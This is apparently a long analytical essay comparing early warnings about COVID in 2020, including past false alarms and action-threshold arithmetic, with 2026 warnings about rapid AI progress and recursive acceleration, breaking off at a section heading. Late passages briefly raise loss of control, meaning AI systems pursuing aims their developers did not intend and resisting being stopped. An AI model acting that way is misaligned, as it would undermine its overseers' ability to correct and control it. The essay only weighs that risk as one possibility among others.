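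The main comparison would be between people in the sample who warned early about COVID and those who did not. If the early warners had also warned about most of the harmless outbreaks, a habit of raising alarms would explain much of their success. If they had raised few false alarms and had also recognized the other serious outbreaks more often than their peers, that would be good evidence that they could tell serious outbreaks from harmless ones.

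The nearest existing work is a study of mpox tweets, which its researchers describe in Sensible Medicine's *Public health experts went on Twitter between May to October 2022*. They set out to find every tweet by people with certain credentials about the risk to children in schools, and judged 82% of the 262 they found inaccurate; all the inaccurate ones exaggerated the danger. Children did turn out to be a small share of patients. *Monkeypox Infection 2022* gives WHO figures for mid-November, when 560 of 46,901 patients of known age (1.2%) were children, and 23 of those children reported exposure at school.

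Collecting all the tweets, rather than only the memorable ones, was an improvement. But the researchers knew how the outbreak had gone when they judged the tweets, and they chose the question because they already thought experts had got it wrong. Some of the tweets they criticized asked schools to have a plan, which can be sensible advice even if no outbreak follows. The researchers also counted tweets rather than people, and one reporter wrote 14 of the 47 accurate ones. Above all, they covered only one question about one outbreak, so they could not tell whether anyone was alarmed about everything.

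Other projects each have part of the design. McAndrew and Reich invited their experts without knowing who would be right, collected numerical forecasts and made the data public, but their surveys covered only three months of one pandemic. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published letter grades for comments posted on the technology forum Hacker News in December 2015. His project suggests that grading a large archive is practical, but the grades were given in hindsight and the comments were not about epidemics.

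Even the ideal study would include only one pandemic of COVID's severity. It could measure false alarms fairly well and identify habitual alarmists, because most people in the sample would have lived through several outbreaks that turned out to be minor. Distinguishing good judgment from luck would be much harder, because each person would have had only one chance to recognize a disaster of that scale.

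## False alarms and the case for acting on low odds

People deciding in early February 2020 whether to heed the warnings had no scored record of past predictions by those who gave them. They could still consider how earlier alarms had turned out and how much they would lose by preparing for a pandemic that never came. Specialists who held back often pointed out that most earlier alarms had ended far better than people feared. That was a good reason to doubt any one warning, but it justified doing nothing only if taking precautions meant losing a lot.

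### Six earlier alarms

The clearest false alarm began in early 1976, when influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers, and it resembled the strain that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, according to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). David Sencer ran the CDC during the outbreak. The 1918 pandemic had killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, and milder ones had followed in 1957 and 1968. The influenza researcher Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, but the next one arrived in 2009.

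Kilbourne wanted the government to vaccinate people at once rather than just stockpile the vaccine, a position he still defended in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine in under three months. On 16 December officials suspended the programme, the Ford Library Museum recounts, because a small number of recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in total. Meanwhile, nobody had found the virus outside Fort Dix. The affair led to a lasting backlash against flu vaccination, and Sencer lost his job over it, according to Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*.

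Most of the harm came from injecting the vaccine rather than making it. Stockpiling it would have cost much of the same money but hurt nobody, and officials could have used the stockpile if the virus had reappeared. There was still a case for Kilbourne's view, because vaccinating the whole country at that autumn's pace would have taken more than a year, and a pandemic would have spread much faster.

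The table compares 1976 with five later alarms. The forecasts for SARS and bird flu come from *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions* (Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian, 2020). The dollar amounts are what US presidents requested or Congress approved, so they leave out what other countries spent.

| Alarm | Warning | Outcome | Cost of the response | Did the response avert the harm? |
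|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A repeat of 1918 | No cases found outside Fort Dix | $135 million, about 450 cases of Guillain-Barré | No |
| SARS, 2003 | 4,432 cases in Canada by June | 188 in Canada, 8,096 worldwide | Mass quarantines, lost travel and trade | Very probably |
| Bird flu, 2005 | Up to 200 million deaths | 455 deaths by 2020 | $7.1 billion | Unclear, as the virus never spread easily between people |
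| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | Up to 65,000 deaths in Britain | 457 in Britain, about 285,000 worldwide | $7.7 billion | Only slightly, as the virus was mild |
| Ebola, 2014 | Up to 1.4 million cases by January | About 30,000 | $5.4 billion | Probably much of it |
| Zika, 2016 | 3 to 4 million infections in the Americas within a year | Thousands of babies born with brain damage, then a steep decline | $1.1 billion | Probably little, as immunity built up |

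Only the 1976 alarm was plainly false. The bird flu figure described what might happen if the virus began to pass easily between people, which it never did. Zika did serious harm. The 2009 pandemic was real, though forecasters underestimated its spread and others overestimated its severity. Nadella and colleagues found two studies that expected 2,000 to 2,500 American cases by June, but there were about 100,000 by then.

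SARS and Ebola are the most misleading items on the list for anyone who remembers only that the catastrophe did not come. Lawrence Gostin's remark about "fire alarms with no fire" does not fit them, because both were real outbreaks that people worked to stop. Taking them as evidence that outbreaks die out by themselves would have been the wrong lesson for 2020.

### How wrong the Ebola forecasts were

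Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic are the best-studied case of experts predicting too much harm. Nadella and colleagues examined 35 predictions from 17 studies made during the epidemic. Of these predictions, 25 implied too many deaths and 10 too few. The worst overestimate, for Liberia, was too high by 456,690 deaths, or nearly 9,500%. The worst underestimate, for Guinea, was 89% too low.

Some of this apparent bias comes from the way the review compared forecasts with outcomes. Twelve of the predictions were worst-case scenarios that assumed nobody would intervene. Governments did intervene, and unsurprisingly 11 of the 12 were too high. Of the other 23, 14 were too high, and 23 coin tosses would produce at least 14 heads about one time in five. Most of the studies forecast cases, not deaths. Where a study gave no fatality rate, Nadella and colleagues assumed that half of the patients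 would die. About 40% of reported patients died, so this assumption alone raised those death forecasts by a quarter.

The review is therefore strong evidence that the forecasts were inaccurate, but weaker evidence that researchers exaggerate when they are not describing a worst case. Forecasts that were too low are also easy to find. One early COVID study's worst-case forecast for Italy was 50,562 cases by the end of May 2020, but the country had more than 230,000.

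The same experts can make both kinds of error within weeks. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes monthly interviews with specialists during a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For December 2019, they gave the district of Mandima a 72% chance of having at least two cases, and it had none. For January, they gave Beni no chance of having more than 20, and it had 22. A health official who discounted all their forecasts after the first error would have had no protection against the second.

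### Alexander's case that people decided badly

In a Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander argued that the bigger failure of early 2020 was in how people responded to low odds, rather than in the forecasts. He accepted that the superforecasters' 3% estimate and the high share prices were about the best predictions available.

His main illustration was a survey about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He had asked members of an online forum how likely it was to work. Regular users, many of whom had paid for it, said 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics said 15%. The people who had signed up were no more optimistic, but they thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the price.

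Alexander thought journalists and officials treated the pandemic the way the comparison group treated cryonics. They heard that a pandemic probably wouldn't happen and considered it no further. He wrote that a journalist who believed the odds were 10% should have put that number in the headline, because a 10% chance of hundreds of thousands of deaths was the most important news of the day. Instead, people waited for proof and took comfort from the small number of American cases. He compared this to staying calm about an approaching asteroid because it was still several weeks away.

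He cited Kelsey Piper as a better example because she told readers to prepare even though she thought a nightmare pandemic was unlikely. He wrote that exact predictions become "almost superfluous" for someone who handles uncertainty that well.

This argument is persuasive for advice like Piper's, which put little burden on readers. Alexander is less convincing when he suggests that the outsiders who were right early may have had the same odds as the experts but reasoned better about what to do. He gives no probabilities for any of these outsiders, and at least one, Robin Hanson, had concluded by mid-February that the virus would spread widely.

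A rule of acting on 10% odds would also have called for action in most of the earlier alarms, and perhaps all of them. False alarms alone don't make the rule a bad one, because nine out of ten warnings given at 10% will come to nothing if people's estimates are well calibrated. The rule is worth following if the tenth precaution saves more than the nine wasted ones cost. The dollar amounts in the table add up to about $21 billion, while Peter Navarro's upper estimate for the economic cost of one severe pandemic was $5.7 trillion. Spending on that scale would have been worthwhile if it prevented even 0.4% of such a loss, but locking down the country six times would not have been.

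### When a precaution is worth its cost

One can make the argument exact with four quantities. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *s* the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The expected benefit is *p* × *L* × *s*, so the precaution is worth taking when that is greater than *C*. Rearranging gives

*p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*)

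The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. It differs between precautions, so a 10% chance may be enough to justify one but not another.

Alexander wrote that quarantine and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe. But he skipped a step, because the chance of averting catastrophe also depends on how well the measures work. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and distancing would prevent half of the harm, distancing offers only the equivalent of a 5% chance of averting catastrophe.

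Suppose that in early February a household spends $300 on food, soap and medicines. It will eventually use nearly all of them, so a false alarm costs it perhaps $30 in waste and trouble. Suppose also that a severe pandemic would cost the household $20,000 in illness and lost income, and that having supplies at home would prevent 5% of that, or $1,000, by sparing it some trips to crowded shops. Buying the supplies is then worthwhile if the chance of a severe pandemic is above 3%. If the supplies were useless afterwards, the household would lose the full $300, and the threshold would be 30%.

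A government that spends $1 billion on developing and buying tests can't recover much of the money, but this hardly matters because the potential loss is so large. If a pandemic would cause a loss of $5.7 trillion, Navarro's figure, tests that prevented just 1% of it would be worth buying even if the chance of a pandemic were only 2%. If they prevented only 0.1%, the chance would have to be at least about 18%, so the case depends on the tests being useful.

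Lockdowns are different because they are so expensive. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, compared the costs and benefits of Britain's restrictions. They subtracted recorded deaths from the half a million that modellers had predicted with minimal measures, and concluded that the restrictions had saved at most about 300,000 lives, or 3 million years of life at ten years each. They put the cost in borrowing and lost economic activity at £1 trillion, or about £333,000 per year of life. The body that approves medicines for Britain's health service usually accepts a cost of no more than £30,000 per year. By that standard, the restrictions would not have been worthwhile even if a pandemic had been certain.

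That comparison is probably too harsh. Frightened people would have stayed at home anyway, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that some of the damage would have happened under any response. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of preventing non-fatal illness. But even if the restrictions caused only a quarter of the cost and a year of life is worth £100,000, the threshold is still 83%.

| Precaution | Net cost | Loss prevented in a pandemic | Action threshold |
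|---|---|---|---|
| Household supplies, used later | $30 | $1,000 | 3% |
| Household supplies, all wasted | $300 | $1,000 | 30% |
| Tests that prevent 1% of the loss | $1 billion | $57 billion | 2% |
| Tests that prevent 0.1% of the loss | $1 billion | $5.7 billion | 18% |
| British restrictions, Wood and colleagues' figures | £1 trillion | £90 billion | Not worthwhile at any odds |
| British restrictions, milder assumptions | £250 billion | £300 billion | 83% |

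The formula leaves out that a false alarm can make people less willing to listen next time, as happened after 1976. This effect is hard to put in dollars, but it is much larger for vaccinations or school closures than for a stockpile of test kits that few people know about.

A government can often wait for more evidence before acting, but some preparations have to start early. Laboratories need weeks to develop and produce tests, so a country that waits for certainty will not have them in time. A lockdown can start within days, so it is reasonable to hold off until the evidence is much stronger. Even then, if infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by five. Low odds in February therefore justified ordering tests and masks, and the tests would then have helped officials judge when more drastic measures were necessary.

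### Two audiences on Fox News

Fox News provides some direct evidence of what happened when people heard a warning early. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity presented the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, one after the other on the channel. Carlson spent much of his programme on 28 January on the virus and continued to warn about it throughout February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March their coverage was similar. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) and its later version, *Opinions as Facts* (2022), used the earlier difference to estimate the effect of the coverage.

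A first survey, at the start of April, covered 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over. Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. Respondents recalled these dates weeks afterwards, and more cautious people may already have preferred Carlson.

To get around the second problem, the team looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with the virus. In some areas, many people happen to have the television on when Hannity's programme airs, and if Fox News is also popular there, more people end up watching him. The team measured how many households were watching other channels at that time, and combined this with Fox News's popularity to predict how much more an area watched Hannity than Carlson. It then compared deaths across counties.

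An area one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 26% more COVID deaths by 28 March and 38% more a week later. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for local differences but did not use the viewing habits, gave 4% for 28 March. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the lower figure as a plausible minimum, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the two estimates differ about sixfold.

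The timing makes it more likely that the effect is real. The difference in coverage was largest in mid-February, the difference in behaviour was largest about two weeks later, and the differences in cases and then deaths followed at similar intervals. A lasting difference between the audiences would not produce that sequence. However, the study compares the programmes only with each other, so it can't show whether Carlson's warnings saved lives or Hannity's dismissals caused deaths.

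The viewers' precautions were mostly easy ones, such as washing their hands more, keeping their distance and avoiding large events. Few stayed at home before the middle of March. If even the lower estimate is right, taking such steps a few days sooner made a measurable difference. Viewers could benefit from acting on Carlson's warning even if he was unreliable in general, and he later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the virus was a Chinese bioweapon.

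### Restrictions a week earlier

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry produced the best-known estimate of what faster government action would have achieved. It concluded that a lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week before the actual one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave (Irish Times, *UK Covid inquiry*, 2025).

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and tests, then reran it with the lockdown on different dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced the death toll on 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths by then. Locking down a week later raised the toll to 132,800. They warned that an earlier lockdown could also have led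 to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures came sooner too.

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (February 2026), Ed Humpherson, the head of Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, criticized the inquiry's summary for saying that modelling had "established" the figure of 23,000. He also reported that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as well as the lockdown. The figure therefore applies to a scenario in which distancing began on 9 March and lockdown on the 16th, a bigger change than the summary implied. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the wording was "too definitive" but said the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

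Wood and colleagues object, more basically, that infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown began. People who died of COVID typically did so a little over three weeks after infection, and working backwards from daily deaths puts the peak in infections before 23 March. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started put it slightly earlier. According to Wood and colleagues, the model behind the 23,000 could not show this because it let transmission change direction only at a few dates chosen to match government decisions. When two of them rebuilt the model with fewer restrictions, it also showed infections falling before the lockdown.

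Their argument seriously challenges the claim that compulsion was necessary, but it is much weaker against the claim that speed mattered. If infections began to fall because people were following the voluntary advice of 16 March, or had become careful on their own, the same changes a week earlier would also have saved lives. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It is less clear how many people would have followed such advice on 9 March, four days after England's first COVID death.

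In other models, acting a week sooner also has a large benefit. *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that Italy would have had 12,800 (44%) fewer deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that England would have had 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, 74% fewer confirmed cases, and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* notes that a similar American estimate grouped many measures together, which limits its usefulness.

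These studies all assume that infections grow until measures begin and then shrink, so they are not independent confirmation. Any model with that assumption will show a large benefit from beginning sooner. The 74% figure is what one would expect if cases had been doubling every 3.6 days.

All of the estimates also concern March, when a pandemic was no longer unlikely. They matter for decisions in early February mainly because of testing. The inquiry found that it was clear by 13 March that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated, and wider testing might have revealed this sooner. Suppose that tests ordered in early February had a one in ten chance of bringing restrictions forward by a week. Using the estimate of 23,000 lives saved, the tests would save 2,300 lives on average if the pandemic came, or 23,000 years of life at ten years each. At £30,000 per year of life,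 that is worth £690 million. A minister who gave the pandemic only a 10% chance should still have been willing to pay up to £69 million for the tests for this reason alone.

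## The comparison between AI and February 2020

The formula for action thresholds works for any danger if someone can roughly estimate the probability and the loss. In 2026, people who compared AI with COVID were mostly making a claim about the probability. They argued that a danger was again growing quickly and visibly, and that most people were again judging it by how little had happened so far.

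The best-known version of the comparison is in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that went viral in February 2026. Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes AI writing tools. He asked readers to think back to February 2020 and wrote that AI was in "the 'this seems overblown' phase of something much, much bigger than Covid".

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo, made the same comparison in his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He wrote that politicians and journalists had treated the pandemic as a remote possibility "long after the timing and scale of the coming global pandemic was obvious" from the trends (quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). This is too harsh on people in 2020, because the trends alone couldn't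 show whether other countries would copy China's closures. But a trend can justify assigning an outcome a substantial probability without making it obvious, so the comparison doesn't depend on the pandemic having been obvious.

### The argument from growth

The argument begins with the time horizons of AI models, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests them. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months. The table shows how long it would take to get from a one-hour horizon to longer ones.

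| Target | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working day (8 hours) | 21 months | 10.5 months |
| A working month (167 hours) | 52 months | 26 months |

Shumer adds a reason why most people would miss this, apart from the general tendency to underestimate exponential growth. He says they either tried AI in 2023 and gave up or use free versions more than a year behind the paid ones. If horizons double every 3.5 months, a year-old tool can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest one. This is probably the best part of his essay, because it explains how sensible people could be wrong about the present as well as the future.

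He also argues that people who work in AI are alarmed because of what has already happened in their own jobs. Like the doctors in Wuhan, they have information that outsiders lack. But a programmer's experience can't show what will happen to nurses or accountants, just as a test report from one hospital couldn't show whether the virus would spread around the world.

The growth argument has forecast AI ability well. Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By 21 February, METR's estimate of the time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours and 30 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports a guess made only weeks earlier, when the longest horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 1 hour and 3 minutes if the model has to succeed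 80% of the time, so whether anyone could leave it to work alone for a day depends on how much failure they can tolerate.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend far beyond one month of work, since progress could speed up once AI automates much of AI research, or slow down around 2030 if developers can't keep adding computing power.

### Epoch's index

Time horizons cover only coding. The research group Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. The method comes from educational testing, which uses it to compare students who sat different exams. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

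The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best index score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. The rise has been linear, which is consistent with the doubling of time horizons because equal steps on an index can represent multiplication, as they do on earthquake scales. Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the choice of unit, whereas COVID cases doubled however people counted them.

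If record scores had kept rising by 14 points a year from their level in late 2024 and early 2025, the record in November 2026 would be 167 to 169. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2. That put the best public model four to six months ahead of the trend, although a single record is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

The index also leaves out a lot. Epoch AI acknowledges that some models look more capable than they are because developers can optimize them for particular benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

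### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important new evidence on the pace of progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows the figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

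| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

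Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In January 2020, by contrast, anyone with the flight numbers could redo the Imperial team's estimate of cases in Wuhan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. He also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes the finding somewhat more credible, since the evidence apparently changed their minds.

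Anthropic's statements had been a little calmer in public than in private. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between the two versions is far smaller than the one between British ministers' public confidence and their modellers' estimates in March 2020, but a reader of the public report would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was.

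The words "well-specified tasks" also matter, because most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which a reader could misread as progress on everything.

A faster pace does not by itself mean that today's models are dangerous. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone worried about AI can fairly reply that most countries also had few cases in February 2020. But in 2020 people could estimate roughly how many deaths a given number of infections would cause, and nobody can estimate harm from benchmark points in the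 same way.

### Whether fast progress brings fast effects

John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, accepted that AI was growing exponentially but objected to the analogy in *AI Is Not Covid* because COVID cases followed a logistic curve. Such a curve begins exponentially and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. This is a weak objection to the warning, because exponential and logistic curves are nearly identical at first. In February 2020 the limit was billions of infections away, and Coogan himself thinks AI has plenty of room to grow.

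He is more persuasive about who would be affected. Almost anyone could catch COVID, but coding tools will change a programmer's work long before they change the work of a surgeon, whose patients "still want him holding the knife". He expected bottlenecks and time to adjust, so he saw little reason for most people to change their plans that month. This is a good answer to someone worried about their job, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because a cyberattack can hit a surgeon's hospital even if the surgeon's job is safe.

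Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) responded to the essay in a piece whose title also begins *Something big is happening in AI*. They agreed that AI could do complex tasks at record speed but called the essay irresponsible. They argued that opening with a pandemic was bound to frighten people, and that frightened people become defensive, miss opportunities and press legislators to restrict the technology. They preferred to present AI as a tool available to everyone, and gave the example of a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and get him the right care.

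Much of this criticism concerns the warning's effects rather than its truth, as did the worry about panic in February 2020. The charge that Shumer wanted people to become "preppers rather than creators" is also unfair, because his main advice was to use AI for an hour a day, whereas the advice about the virus was to avoid it. But Chilson and Frazier are right that AI differs from the virus in one important way, which is that it has benefits people would lose if governments restricted it. That loss counts against any restriction and raises its action threshold. It hardly affects modest precautions such as testing models before release.

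The most serious challenge comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how quickly AI has its effects. In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They add that analysis should start from this delay, since governments could also reform how they test drugs.

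They also see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to check and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

On this view, slow institutions have nearly the opposite effect from 2020. The virus spread unless governments and the public acted, so slowness made things worse. AI can't take over an accounting firm's work until the firm reorganises around it, so slowness delays the effect on jobs. The argument is weaker for harms that don't require anyone's cooperation. A criminal who uses AI to write malicious software doesn't have to wait for institutions to adapt, so their slowness would be as much of a problem as it was with COVID. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they expect capable models to remain widely available and call society's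 resilience the most neglected defence.

### Where the two cases differ

| | COVID in February 2020 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect growth | A theory tested on earlier epidemics | Trends fitted to past results |
| What people measured | Infected people | Benchmark scores and task lengths |
| Precedents | Several pandemics and two contained coronaviruses | None that is close |
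| Time until forecasts could be checked | Weeks | Months for abilities, years for most harms |
| Feared harm | Illness and death | Lost jobs, misuse, loss of human control |

Epidemiologists could explain why cases would grow and also how much transmission people had to prevent to stop them. A fitted trend contains no such explanation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to supply part of one. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning, starting from METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed, is roughly this:

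1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. It must grow three times as fast if it used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.
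2. Researchers improve efficiency by combining their own labour with computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the rate of improvement takes 3², or nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the current figure must be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits well. But the second step is a simple assumption that greatly affects the answer. The range of 4 to 9 assumes that labour accounts for half of the process. The range would be about 3 to 5 if labour accounted for two-thirds, and 8 to 27 if it accounted for one-third.

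Cotra then points out that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. It compounds if better AI adds to research labour faster than further improvements become harder to find. Otherwise, progress slows down again. The balance between these two effects is the closest equivalent in AI to whether R0 is above or below 1, but nobody has measured it nearly as well as epidemiologists had measured R0 by the end of January 2020. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

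Another difference is that a rising count of confirmed cases meant more people had fallen sick, whereas a higher AI benchmark score doesn't itself harm anyone. Errors in the COVID count were also easier to interpret. Wuhan reported too few cases because it lacked tests, so a careful reader knew the true number was higher. Public benchmark scores can overstate what AI does in practice, because developers optimize for the tests, but they can also understate how capable the best models are, because companies have stronger models they haven't released.

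People disagreed about the right precedent for COVID, but they disagree much more widely about the right one for AI. In 2020 they argued about whether the virus was more like SARS or the 1918 influenza, both respiratory epidemics with a known toll. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Anyone who thinks AI will soon improve itself will reject those precedents, because electricity never helped to invent better electricity in the same way. But they have no better precedent, so they can't claim a base rate either.

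Good Judgment Open's question about COVID cases took 52 days to settle, while Shumer's forecast about office jobs allows up to five years. The slower timetable gives governments more time to prepare, unless Cotra's extrapolation is right. But the public has to wait much longer to learn whose warnings were sound, and people who were wrong can keep saying the effects are still to come.

The last row of the table probably matters most. Nearly everyone who warned about COVID feared the same thing, and the same evidence about transmission and severity was relevant to all of them. Warnings about AI combine dangers that need separate evidence. Job losses depend on whether employers can rely on AI and reorganise around it. Misuse depends on what a few malicious people can do with AI and how well others can defend themselves. Loss of control depends on whether AI systems pursue aims their developers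 did not intend, and whether people could still stop them. Growth in ability makes all of these more plausible, but nobody can tell from a benchmark score which will happen, and slow changes in hiring are very weak evidence about the risk of losing control.

### Shumer's claims since February

Shumer has been most clearly right about software. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and return to finished work. By 1 March, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) tentatively estimated that AI could complete half of a class of easily checked coding tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had helped its engineers with software migrations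 that were otherwise infeasible and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Shumer also predicted that February's models would be obsolete within a year, and they were obsolete within about nine months.

He was too confident about other work. He told readers that if AI "even kind of works" for a task today, they could be almost certain that it would do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Those six months ended in August, and in November the best models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch is a single organisation, and the test doesn't show which of its tasks AI could partly do in February. Still, the result counts against a claim as strong as "near perfectly".

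His claims about jobs are harder to judge. He thought AI would be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, though the economic effects would take longer. He also cited a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate such changes. One of its examples is GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, which Schrittwieser had used alongside time horizons to support his forecast.

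The economic evidence so far favours the critics. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker outside the seven largest technology companies. Margins could stay flat if competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers. Revenue per worker is better evidence, because it should rise if many companies were producing as much with fewer people. But eight months is early for a change that Shumer expected to take up to five years, and both he and Kapoor and colleagues would predict flat figures at this stage.

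His practical advice holds up better than his timetable. Following it for six months costs $120 for a $20 monthly subscription, but it also takes about 180 hours at an hour a day. That is worth doing for someone who works at a screen and can practise on tasks they have to do anyway, even if the chance of serious disruption is low, but Coogan's surgeon could reasonably wait.

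## The record and interests of those who warn about AI

People can't tell from benchmark scores how much to fear AI, so many ask instead whether those giving the warnings deserve trust. The COVID evidence supports checking whether they have made specific, dated claims, kept a record that includes their wrong predictions, and given reasons that outsiders can inspect. It also helps if they have acted on their belief against their own interests. These checks are easier to apply to AI than they were to the virus, because people have published AI forecasts for years and many can now be compared with what happened.

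### Whether the worried forecasters were more accurate

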